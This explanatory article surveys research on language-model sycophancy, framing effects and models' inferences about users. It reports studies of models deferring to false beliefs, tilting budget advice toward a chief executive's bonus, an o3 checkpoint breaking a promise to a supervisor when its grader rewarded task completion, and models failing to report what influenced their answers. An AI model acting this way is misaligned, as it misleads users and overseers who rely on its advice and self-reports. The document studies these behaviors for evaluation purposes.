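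One study gave multiple-choice questions to two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), and kept the questions that the models answered correctly under neutral wording. It then added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer and attributed it to the user ("I believe the answer is..."), an acquaintance, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts or a lookup tool. Credible outside sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did, though the user had more influence than an acquaintance with no credentials. The lookup tool's answer was especially influential when a model called the tool itself, but a user reporting the same result influenced most models nearly as much.

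A professor differs from a user in many ways, so Shapira and colleagues also varied reliability alone. The prompt described an independent source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and models followed it more often as the percentage rose. Only the percentage changed, so a reaction to a prestigious word like "professor" is unlikely to explain the result. In another test, the user and an outside source each endorsed a different wrong answer, and the researchers swapped the answers between them so that neither had the more tempting one overall. Models that changed their answer usually chose the more credible source's answer over the user's.

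A model can follow a source that looks reliable without weighing its evidence well. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure such as customer retention. One source described a sensible method but reported impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for a survey of 2,400 customers. The impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did. When asked for a statistical review of the retention claim alone, every model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases, and they often endorsed the source anyway. A response that grows with apparent reliability therefore shows that the model is sensitive to signs of reliability, which can be superficial.

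Shapira and colleagues also compared how often models adopted suggestions from users and from credible sources. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had initially got wrong. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the credible sources', while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected most of the good corrections. Sonnet deferred more overall, but the source also made more difference to its answers. Its odds of adopting a suggestion were about 14 times as high when the suggestion came from a credible source rather than the user, compared with 1.4 times for Opus.

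To find out whether the two behaviors have a common cause, the researchers searched two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for weights that contributed to following a user's mistaken beliefs. They selected 1,000 weights, out of billions, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, textbooks and tools. As a control, the researchers removed random weights of similar size from the same parts of the models. When they repeated the search using only claims from outside sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. Two searches based on sycophancy alone shared 70% to 85% of their weights, so the overlap between the two behaviors is only partial.

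These results concern explicit claims, which are much stronger evidence than a choice between equivalent phrases. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that the same mechanism produces flattering feedback or excessive validation of a user's moral views. The results are most relevant to factual questions and less relevant to requests for advice, such as whether to invest in a friend's startup.

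### What a third party's opinion can control for

When a user's opinion influences a model more than an acquaintance's does, the extra influence is the part that looks most like sycophancy. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) built a method around this comparison in *BASIL*. They asked models for probabilities using prompts that contained no opinion, the opinion of a named third person ("[name] believes..."), or the user's own ("I believe..."). The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was acceptable in a particular culture.

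The method measures shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite. A shift of 0.62, for example, takes an estimate from 50% to about 65%, and a shift of 0.08 takes it to 52%. The results for six models were:

| Model | Shift after a third party's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
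| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The further shift was statistically significant in every model. In the two smallest, nearly the whole effect depended on the opinion being the user's, while GPT-4o-mini reacted mostly to the presence of an opinion, whoever held it. The exact sizes are less certain, because the smallest model's user-specific shift fell from 1.16 to 0.35 when Atwell and colleagues sampled five answers to each question instead of taking one with the randomness turned off.

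Atwell and colleagues also tested whether the shift makes the model less rational. They elicited each model's prior and likelihoods, used Bayes' rule to calculate what its final estimate should have been, and measured how far that was from the estimate it gave. The user's opinion generally increased this error where the model's estimate was already too high and reduced it where the estimate was too low. Pushing estimates upward would do this almost automatically, so a smaller error doesn't show that the model made a good inference. The calculation also leaves out the user's opinion, so a model that sensibly treated that opinion as a little extra evidence would move away from the benchmark and look less rational.

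The third-party condition is also an imperfect control, and subtracting its effect can underestimate or overestimate sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues point out that someone who mentions only one outside opinion may be hinting at their own. The third-party condition would then already include some sycophancy toward the user, so the estimate would be too low. But a user may also know more about the situation than a stranger with a randomly chosen name. Part of the further shift would then be a reasonable weighing of evidence, and the estimate would be too high. Giving both people the same stated knowledge, and having the user say that they disagree with the third party, would reduce both problems.

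### Extra evidence or a wish to please

A model might give special weight to the user's opinion for two reasons. It might treat that opinion as better evidence than a stranger's and change its estimate of the facts. Or it might keep its estimate but give the answer the user would like. Changing who will see the answer can help separate these reasons, because the user's opinion is equally good evidence whether or not the user reads the reply.

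Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent factual grader would see it. In both cases, they also told the models that the score depended only on correctness. The user's false belief shifted answers by about the same amount in each condition.

This could have happened because the models ignored the audience, so the researchers asked comprehension questions and added a second decision to some prompts. RELAY earned points only if the user received the response, while SAFE earned a fixed number either way. When RELAY was worth 0.8 points and SAFE 0.4, the better choice depended on the audience. When RELAY was worth 0.3 and SAFE 0.5, SAFE was always better, so the researchers could detect a model that chose RELAY whenever the user would receive the response. They concluded that the models understood the audience and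 could use that information.

The result is good evidence against a deliberate attempt to win the user's approval on factual questions. It is weaker evidence against a habit of agreeing, since a model that learned in training to agree with statements beginning "I believe" might do so for any audience. Telling the model that only correctness counts may also have removed much of its reason to please anyone.

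*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) shows a clearer case of serving someone's interests. It asked eight models how much of a research program or marketing campaign a fictional company should cut. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million, and projected income was just above or just below this target. Two sentences specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The facts about the investment were the same throughout, and the instructions called for objective advice.

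When the projection fell short, models increased their recommended cuts by 8.1% of the budget if they reported to the chief executive, 4.3% if they reported to the auditor and 3.5% if they reported to the board. Some response to a shortfall is reasonable, so the gap between the chief executive and the auditor matters most. It was 3.8 percentage points (one-sided p = 0.065). The gap between the chief executive and the other two combined was 4.2 points (p = 0.027). The shortfall had no detectable effect under any reporting line when the decision was about an equipment purchase that didn't affect operating income. In a follow-up with four models that all reported to the chief executive, the shortfall raised cuts by 12.2 points when the bonus went to the chief executive and by 4.2 points when it went to a colleague.

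The effect is modest and varies between models. Five of the eight showed a significant response to the chief executive's bonus, and So and Imas had used pilot tests to pick models they expected to differ in responsiveness. The supervisor's identity is not evidence of whether the research is worthwhile, so extra evidential weight can't explain the effect. Nobody told the models that the chief executive wanted the cut. They apparently inferred this from the bonus and acted on it, so trying to please someone can depend on inferring their intent rather than being an alternative to it.

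This result may differ from Shapira and colleagues' because the type of question differs. A multiple-choice question has a correct answer, whereas a question about a research budget leaves room to favor someone without saying anything false. Advice about the friend's startup is more like the budget question.

An experiment on user opinions could distinguish the explanations by changing the user's knowledge, the audience and the user's hopes separately. If the user endorses answer A, the predictions are:

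| Change to the prompt | Extra evidential weight | Calculated wish to please | Habit of agreeing with "I believe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user admits to guessing | Shift shrinks | Shift remains | Shift remains |
| The user will never see the answer | Shift remains | Shift shrinks | Shift remains |
| The user believes A but hopes for B | Toward A | Toward B | Toward A |

The predictions are approximate. Someone who admits to guessing may also be less bothered by contradiction, so even a purely sycophantic model might agree with them a little less.

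### Putting two parties' wishes in conflict

A model that seems to serve the user may instead be producing whatever it expects a grader to reward. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, usually rewarding the behavior that users and developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell whose preferences a model follows when the grader's differ from those of users and developers.

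Højmark and colleagues trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what each party wanted. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the models had no such behavior to copy. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognize a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between a grader and users as a test and wrote its code the way users preferred. A model told that only a private grader will see its answer might also disbelieve the claim or recognize a test.

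Their first attempts changed beliefs about one party at a time and ran into the same problem as BASIL's third-party condition. A model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favored a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers call this belief transfer. To prevent it, they trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ while the developer $D$ prefers the alternative, and another copy to believe the reverse. With $R$ as the rate at which the model uses $f$, the basic measure is

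$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The researchers usually converted the rates to log-odds, so that a feature the model almost always used could still show a change.

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible, but it means the method is least well tested for loyalty to users.

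They then applied it to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then faced a coding problem it could complete only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. When the preferences were reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

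The late checkpoint's mix of kept and broken promises is much easier to explain if the checkpoint has a fairly stable aim, doing what the grader rewards, but different beliefs about what the grader rewards. Its behavior looks erratic if we see only which promises it kept and which it broke.

The same approach could work for the startup question if researchers can train the model. One copy would learn that users who mention the chance of failure want a firm "no" and that graders prefer a balanced answer. Another copy would learn the reverse. If the model uses the gloomy wording to give users the answer they want, the first copy should say "no" and the second "uncertain". If it follows the graders' preference, the answers should be swapped. If both copies say "no", and direct questions confirm that they learned the preferences, neither party's wishes explain the answer, and it is more likely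 that the model is reacting to the words themselves.

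## Asking models what they inferred, and testing whether the inference drives the answer

The designs so far use changes in a model's answers to work out what it inferred. A simpler method is to ask the model. For the question about the friend's startup, an experimenter could ask how worried the user seems about losing the money, and check whether the model rates the worry higher when the user mentions the 40% chance of failure than when they mention the 60% chance of success.

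A model might notice the worry and not act on it, or act on it and not mention it. So after measuring the inference, the experimenter can try to transfer it by giving the model's estimate to a reader who never saw the original wording and checking whether the estimate alone changes the advice. The experimenter can also try to block the inference by stating the facts that the wording only hinted at and checking whether the framing effect disappears.

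### Eliciting a model's assumptions about the user

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, developed two prompts to measure what a model infers about a user. One asks for the model's three most likely "mental models" of the user, with a probability for each. The other asks for scores from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as how much the user is seeking validation, emotional support or information, and how right the user is. Both prompts tell the model to write its assumptions before its reply, in the same output.

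The researchers applied these prompts to requests for personal advice, Reddit posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly, trivia questions, questions about cancer and ordinary chats. The word "validation" appeared in about 26% of the assumptions about personal advice and conflicts, but only 2% of those about ordinary chats.

The scores also change with the user's wording. These are the averages for trivia questions:

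| What the user adds to the question | User is seeking validation | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| "I think it's" and the correct answer | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| "I think it's" and a wrong answer | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| "I don't think it's" and the correct answer | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The models inferred from either opinion that the user wanted confirmation, and used their own knowledge to judge whether the user was right. In a set of paired messages, those that hinted at a wish for reassurance ("Does this email sound okay? I'm worried I came off annoying") averaged 0.83 for validation-seeking, while those that asked for specific criticism on the same topics averaged 0.34. The method can therefore pick up a change in inferred intent, although these differences aren't framing effects, because the paired messages make different requests. An experimenter could use the method in the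 same way on two equivalent frames.

People agreed moderately with the models' assumptions. The largest models' scores ranked messages the same way human annotators did about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An interpretation that fits a message between people can be wrong for the same message sent to an AI. In Cheng and colleagues' user study, some participants judged what kind of support a message's writer was mainly seeking, while others imagined sending the message to an AI and said what kind they would expect. For messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance, reassurance or empathy made up 94% of answers in the human version and 58% in the AI version. For the Reddit posts, the figures were 68% and 54%. The two groups answered slightly different questions, and someone might want comfort from an AI without expecting to get it. However, in a follow-up with more closely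 matched questions, people again expected more information and practical help from AI.

If this is right, a model could make a genuine inference from a user's wording and still be wrong about what the user wants. In terms of Bayes' rule, its likelihoods would describe how people talk to each other.

### When to ask

Asking a model to state its assumption before it replies can change the reply, because the model then continues from text that includes the assumption. Cheng and colleagues found that replies written after the assumptions were at least as sycophantic as usual. In a framing experiment, asking first could create the effect that the question is supposed to explain. A model that would otherwise have ignored the gloomy wording might write that the user is worried and therefore advise caution.

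If a model is asked what it inferred about the user only after it replies, the question can't affect the reply, but the reply can affect what the model reports. A model that has just advised against investing can infer from its own "no" that the user seemed worried. An experimenter could test for this by replacing the "no" with a "yes" that the model never gave, then asking how worried the user seemed. If the reported worry drops, the model is basing its report at least partly on the answer.

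When a model gives advice in one run and reports its inference in another, neither response can influence the other. But the report then describes a different run from the one that produced the advice, so the experimenter can compare averages but can't explain any single answer. Asking a model to judge someone's worry may also prompt an inference it would not have made while giving advice. In simulated conversations, Cheng and colleagues got similar assumptions whether they asked for them separately or along with the reply. This is some evidence that the scores are stable, but not that the model uses those assumptions when nobody asks about them.

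The wording of the question about the inference also matters. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked models that read text and images what they would answer if one input were missing. The original prompt included a sentence saying that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Without that sentence, the median predicted share of changed answers rose from 10.3% to 32.0% on one dataset. Across four alternative wordings, the models still underestimated how many answers would change in 52 of 64 comparisons. An experimenter who asks "How worried is the user?" should therefore also ask "How confident is the user?" and counterbalance the two.

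### Whether reports identify what changed the answer

Current models often fail to mention what influenced them. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Did the Model Use That?* by comparing models' answers with and without a user's suggestion in the prompt. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it present, but at most once in four attempts without it. They counted it as not influential if the model rejected it, or gave the suggested answer at least three times in four without it. They also told each model to finish by naming any information its answer relied on.

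Nine of eleven frontier models credited the user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had been influential. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of these cases, but also in 65% of those where the suggestion had made no difference. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%. A standard summary averages the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of other suggestions that it correctly leaves out. Always crediting the user, never doing so and guessing all score 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 66%, and none of the eleven scored higher.

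Zhou and colleagues used training to improve models' final statements about what influenced their answers. They took a model's own responses and rewrote only the final statement, so that it named the suggestion when the removal test showed an influence and said "none" otherwise. This training raised the final-statement score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 49% to 86%. Training a model to acknowledge the influence in its *reasoning* worked less well. The reasoning scored 74%, but the final statement stayed at 50%. A model's final statement that nothing influenced its answer is therefore weak evidence, since the model may have acknowledged an influence in its reasoning.

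A slight change in presentation is harder for a model to name as an influence than a suggested answer. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) asked four models whether to check safety evidence before launching a product, such as a fraud detection system. In selected borderline cases, the study replaced a mention of miscellaneous background records with a mention of a report that the model could search for. This changed 48% to 80% of the decisions, depending on the model, but only 20% to 68% of the explanations mentioned it. Models also cited changes that often did not alter their decisions. When the stated probability of a problem rose to 70%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in at least 92% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

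Tafveez picked cases where a change was likely, so these rates don't apply to decisions in general. The two descriptions of the evidence also differed in more than emphasis, since one promised a specific document. Still, a model's explanation seems a poor guide to whether presentation affected its decision.

#### Asking a second model

A model has what philosophers call *privileged access* to its own workings if it has better information about them than an outside reader does. Without that access, its report is only another reading of the prompt, and a different model could give an equally good one.

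Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, compared the two on behavior they found by searching real conversations. In one example, a user asked the open model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". The model misstated the range of numbers that the function produces in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30. The original names suggest what the programmer wanted the function to do, so Gemma may have inferred that intent and described the intended function instead of the actual one.

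Karvonen and colleagues then showed models their own responses and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed the response. Training on the results of thousands of such edits made the models much better at this, including on Reddit posts where the user had added an opinion. But Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well as the trained models when it read the same transcripts, even though it was judging another model's responses. A second model trained on the same data about the first model also matched the first model's accuracy. The researchers therefore found no evidence that models have privileged access to what drives their own answers. Giving Opus 4.8 tools that interpret a model's internal activity didn't improve its predictions.

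Other recent studies also cast doubt on models' reports about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations. The predictions were no more accurate than the models' answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and asking models about themselves led them to understate harmful behavior. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment in which models seemed to report their internal states, and found that simple classifiers with access only to the prompt did just as well.

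However, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that frontier models do have privileged access to how they will behave, though success on one task doesn't reliably carry over to others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. The survey calls the overall evidence mixed.

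A practical step in a framing experiment is to put the question to a second model as well. If both say that the gloomy wording suggests worry, their agreement is good evidence of what the wording conveys to a competent reader, which the information leakage account depends on. It is not evidence that the worry affected the first model's advice. Asking for a fuller explanation may not help. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that one way of prompting models for explanations made the explanations look more like human ones but less faithful to what the models did.

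### Changing the assumption without changing the words

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether assumptions drive replies, by altering the models' internal activity directly. As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called hidden states. The researchers averaged these into a single list $h$ for each prompt and trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts an assumption score from it:

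$$\text{predicted score} = v \cdot h + b$$

The list $v$ gives the direction in which the hidden states change as the score rises. To *steer* the model, the researchers added a multiple of this direction to its hidden states while it wrote a reply:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it, while the user's words stay the same.

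In two Llama models, steering toward the assumption that the user wanted emotional support consistently made replies more emotionally validating and less direct. Steering toward the assumption that the user wanted information made them less validating. Unexpectedly, steering toward the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made replies more evasive. Steering had small effects on how far the models accepted a user's premises, and weak, inconsistent effects on factual questions.

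This comes closer to showing causation than any self-report does, but the researchers may not have changed the model's own assumption. Of the 63 probes, 45 learned to predict a different model's scores, such as GPT-4o's scores from Llama's hidden states. The direction might therefore represent emotional language in the message rather than a conclusion about what the user wants. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may capture correlated features of the language.

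Steering can also test the reports themselves. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) distinguishes an accurate report from a *grounded* one, which would change if the internal state changed. When Cheng and colleagues steered the Llama models and asked for their assumptions, the reported score moved in the expected direction for 17 of 27 probes in the larger model and 15 of 36 in the smaller one. The larger model's reports therefore seem partly grounded, while the smaller model's usually didn't follow a change that was supposed to alter the assumption.

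### Passing on the inference without the frame

Psychologists can't steer a person's hidden states, but they can give one person's inference to another. Leong and colleagues did this in their first experiment by splitting an ordinary framing experiment into two halves. They tested 414 undergraduates, using the example of the basketball player who made 40% of his shots.

Participants in the first half, called modelers, read either that the player "made 40%" of his shots or that he "missed 60%". They then estimated the shooting record of a typical high-school player instead of rating him. Each estimate went to a different participant, called a recipient, who also read a description of the player in both wordings ("made 40% of his shots and missed 60%") and rated his value to the team from 0 to 10. A control group read only one wording and rated the player.

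The frame changed what the modelers thought was typical. Those who read "made" estimated that a typical player makes 42% of his shots, while those who read "missed" put it at 49%. This fits the idea that speakers mention whatever is unusually plentiful, so that "missed 60%" suggests more misses than normal. The recipients then showed a framing effect without having seen a one-sided description:

| Group | Rating after "made" | Rating after "missed" | Difference | Standardized difference (d) |
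|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (saw one frame) | 4.93 | 3.42 | 1.51 | 0.81 |
| Recipients (saw an estimate and both wordings) | 5.50 | 4.46 | 1.04 | 0.40 |

For the recipients, "after" refers to what their modeler had read. The standardized difference, d, is the gap divided by the spread of the ratings. It fell by half, but the gap itself fell by only about a third. Much of the drop in d comes from a wider spread among the recipients, who were responding to very different estimates. The two effects did not differ significantly.

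The experiment shows that the inference is enough to produce a framing effect, but not that it accounts for half or two-thirds of the usual one. Recipients probably paid more attention to a typical record printed next to the player's own than people pay to a vague impression, which would make the recipients' effect too large. Some people in the control group may never have thought about typical players, just as a model might not consider a user's worry until somebody asks. The scenario also called the player's record "quite unusual", which encouraged everyone to think about what was normal. The negative connotation of "missed" could have influenced the modelers' estimates, although Leong and colleagues point out that people draw similar inferences from neutral descriptions of cups of water and dice.

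#### A proposed version for language models

The same design should work with fresh instances of a language model, meaning separate conversations with no shared memory, though nobody seems to have tried it yet. For the startup question, it could look like this:

| Instance | What it reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Control | One frame | Advice |
| Modeler | One frame | An estimate of the user's worry, from 0 to 100 |
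| Recipient | Both probabilities and a modeler's estimate | Advice |

The modeler should pass on only a number, because a written explanation could repeat the gloomy phrase. Giving the recipients both probabilities should remove most of the original framing effect, as it did when Zhang and colleagues rewrote their prompts that way.

Suppose the control instances advise against investing in 20% of runs after the hopeful frame and 50% after the gloomy one. The modelers' estimates of worry average 40 and 65, and the recipients who get those estimates advise against it in 25% and 40% of runs. The reported worry is enough to shift the advice by 15 points, half the full 30-point framing effect. The other 15 points could come from a bias toward the words or from an inference the experimenter didn't ask about, such as the user's doubts about the friend.

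If the recipients' advice doesn't shift, they may not be using the number at all. The experimenter could test this by giving some recipients chosen estimates, from 0 to 100, which would show how strongly the advice depends on the number. The advice could also shift too much, if the model overreacts to stated worry as Gui and Toubia's simulated shoppers did to a stated price.

### Supplying the facts that a frame hints at

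As in the recruiter example, people who already know what a frame implies should respond to it less. Leong and colleagues' second experiment tested this with 364 people, many of them basketball fans. Participants rated a player who "made 60%" or "missed 40%" of his free throws, and took a six-question quiz about the NBA, the top American league. Anyone who follows the league would know that 60% is very poor for an NBA player.

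The estimated framing effect was 2.27 points for people who got every basketball quiz question wrong and 0.56 for those who got every question right. Because the experts might have been less suggestible overall, the same people also rated a medical treatment described as "85% survive" or "15% die". The estimates for the treatment were 2.46 and 2.38, respectively, so basketball knowledge reduced the effect only for basketball.

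The change in the framing effect with quiz score was only modestly significant (p = 0.036), and an unplanned analysis found it in women but not in men, who showed no framing effect for the player at any level of knowledge. Even someone who knew the league's averages perfectly might respond a little to the frame, because it can also reveal what the speaker thinks of the player.

A researcher could imitate this with a language model by using a real sport and an invented one. The model's training data presumably includes normal free-throw records, but it can't include what is normal in the invented sport. If the model infers the average from the frame, the framing effect should be larger for the invented sport and should shrink when the prompt states the average.

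#### The information cards

The closest existing test with models is the card experiment by Chandramouli and Gernand. In the disease problem and its variants, six models could open up to two, three or four of seven cards before choosing between the safe option and the gamble. The cards covered matters such as cost, timing, reliability and the worst case. These were the gaps between gain and loss wording in how often each model chose the safe option, in percentage points:

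| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The researchers had set a 10-point margin and required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie inside it. Only 2 of the 18 comparisons with cards met this standard: GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two. Another 6 were inconclusive. For Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini, the gap grew as the limit rose from two cards to four.

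The facts on the cards can shift the answers on their own, so a narrower gap between gain and loss wording doesn't establish that more information makes most models less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, for example by listing extra side effects. With gain wording, the models already chose the safe option in 83% to 100% of runs without any cards, so they had little room to choose it more often. A push toward the safe option therefore showed up mostly under loss wording, and it would have narrowed the gap even if the models were as sensitive to wording as before.

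Across all versions of the scenarios, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap fell from 30 points with no cards to 8 with four. But the effect of loss wording was about −2.1 in both cases when measured in log-odds, which allow for the limited room for change near 100%.

The cards also repeated the outcomes in both wordings, since the "Benefits" card described what would be saved and the "Worst case" card described what would be lost. Part of the reduction may therefore have the same cause as in Kühberger's experiment, where people read both halves of the outcome. The format also differed, because a model with no cards answered immediately, while the others first had to choose which cards to read. A cleaner test would give every model the same cards, balance them between the two options, and include a condition with equally long but irrelevant cards.

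Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the scenarios to 198 students, who could decide how many cards to open. After opening none or one, students chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. After opening two or more, they showed no clear difference. But the loss scenarios always came last and covered different topics. Students who open more cards may also differ from those who don't, so the cards may not explain this pattern.

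For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from one version of one scenario, which included the phrase "400 people will die for certain". The models may have recognized the famous disease problem, or reacted to the mention of death. Missing facts about the two programs are a less likely explanation, because the same cards were available under both wordings.

The cards describe the options but not the user, so they can't block an inference about what the user wants. For the startup question, the prompt could block that inference by stating the user's attitude in the same words under both frames, such as "I'd be somewhat upset to lose this money." If the gloomy wording works by suggesting worry, it should then matter less, because the prompt already states how worried the user is. The control would be an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

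### When the report and the answer agree or disagree

Suppose a model rates the user as more worried under the gloomy frame and also gives more cautious advice. The inference may have driven the advice, or the phrase "not turning out well" may have separately raised the estimate and made the advice more cautious. The case for inference is much stronger if supplying the estimate reproduces the shift in advice and stating the user's attitude removes it. Comparing many questions also helps, because if the model is using its inference, its advice should change most on the questions where its estimate of the user's worry changes most.

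If the advice changes but the reported worry doesn't, a bias toward the words becomes more likely. But the models that Zhou and colleagues tested usually failed to mention influences even when the prompt asked about them, so a missing report is weak evidence. The experimenter may also have asked about the wrong inference. For example, the model could think that the user is calm but has learned something bad about the friend. An open-ended question, like the request for three mental models of the user, is more likely to reveal this than a single score.

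In the opposite case, the reported worry changes but the advice doesn't. This may be good judgment, since an adviser can notice a client's worry and decide it has no bearing on whether the investment is sound. It can also mean that the model fails to use information it can report, as when the models Robinson and colleagues tested followed advice that they rated as harmful when asked. If the prompt states that the user isn't worried, and the model then reports no worry but its advice under the gloomy frame is as cautious as before, inferred worry is probably not the reason for the caution.

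## Comparing model shifts with what human listeners infer

If a model rates the user as more worried after the gloomy wording, experimenters usually judge whether the increase is reasonable by comparing it with human data. Researchers can collect these data in three ways, and a model can match people on one measure but not another.

| Benchmark | What researchers measure | What a match would show |
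|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Which wording people use in a known situation | The model's inference is accurate |
| Listener | What people conclude about the situation from the wording | The model interprets the wording as people do |
| Decision | What people choose after reading the wording | The model's choices move as far as people's do |

We can use speaker data from Sher and McKenzie's dice experiment to calculate what a listener should infer. After three black rolls out of six, 83% of participants with a mostly white die reported the black rolls, compared with 36% of those with a mostly black one. Suppose everyone else reported the white rolls, and a listener initially thinks the two dice equally likely. After hearing "three black", the listener should put the probability of the mostly white die at 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or 70%. After "three white", it should be 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or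 21%. A model's accuracy depends on how close its answers are to these figures, whether or not human listeners match them. Answers of 95% and 5%, for example, would overstate the evidence in the wording even if people gave them too.

Listener data can't establish that an inference is accurate, because listeners can share a mistake. Holmes and colleagues describe a study by Chestnut and Markman in which participants read a report on scientific evidence that girls and boys do equally well at math. Participants were more likely to judge boys naturally more skilled when the report used sentences like "Girls are just as good as boys at math" than when it compared boys to girls. They may have been right about the writer, since someone who treats boys as the standard may well hold the stereotype, but their judgment about girls and boys goes against the evidence in the report. A model that made the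 same judgment would match the listener data while repeating the stereotype.

Decision data are even less suited to testing accuracy, because a choice also depends on the chooser's values and biases. *On glasses half full or half empty*, an analysis of the rationality debate, argues that we must settle how a rational reader would interpret the options before we can ask whether a choice is rational. Human decisions also shift in ways that are hard to defend. Leong's participants, for example, responded just as strongly when a computer had supposedly picked the phrase at random. A model whose choices shift exactly as much as people's may therefore have learned a human bias.

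Speaker data have to come from situations similar to the one being tested. In *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (2021), Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman found that people describing proportions tend to mention the part that has grown, and also tend to mention the larger part. Someone who says that a startup has a 60% chance of success may therefore just be giving the larger number. Mentioning the 40% chance of failure departs from that habit, so it is a stronger clue to the speaker's intent. If the chance of success were 40%, mentioning success would be the stronger clue.

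### Measuring the size of an inference

Mühlenbernd's study of exact and approximate numbers uses human listeners as a benchmark, with data from an experiment by Solt and colleagues. Each of the 371 participants read one of six short dialogues, such as one about the price of a bicycle. In some versions the listener needed an exact figure, as an insurance agent would, and in others the listener didn't, as with a friend. Participants rated the speaker from 1 to 7 on being competent, knowledgeable, well prepared, helpful, likeable and pedantic.

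Ten effects were statistically significant. Five were overall differences between exact and approximate speakers; for instance, approximate speakers seemed less competent. The other five were interactions, in which the advantage of being exact was larger when the listener needed precision.

Mühlenbernd put the same questions to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each one 10 times. To compare the size of a model's effect, $\Delta_M$, with the human effect, $\Delta_H$, the study defines an *effect size ratio*:

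$$\text{ESR} = \frac{|\Delta_M|}{|\Delta_H|}$$

A ratio of 1 is a perfect match, a higher ratio means that the model exaggerates, and a lower one means that it underreacts. The *calibration deviation score* is the average distance from 1 across all $n$ effects:

$$\text{CDS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\text{ESR}_i - 1|$$

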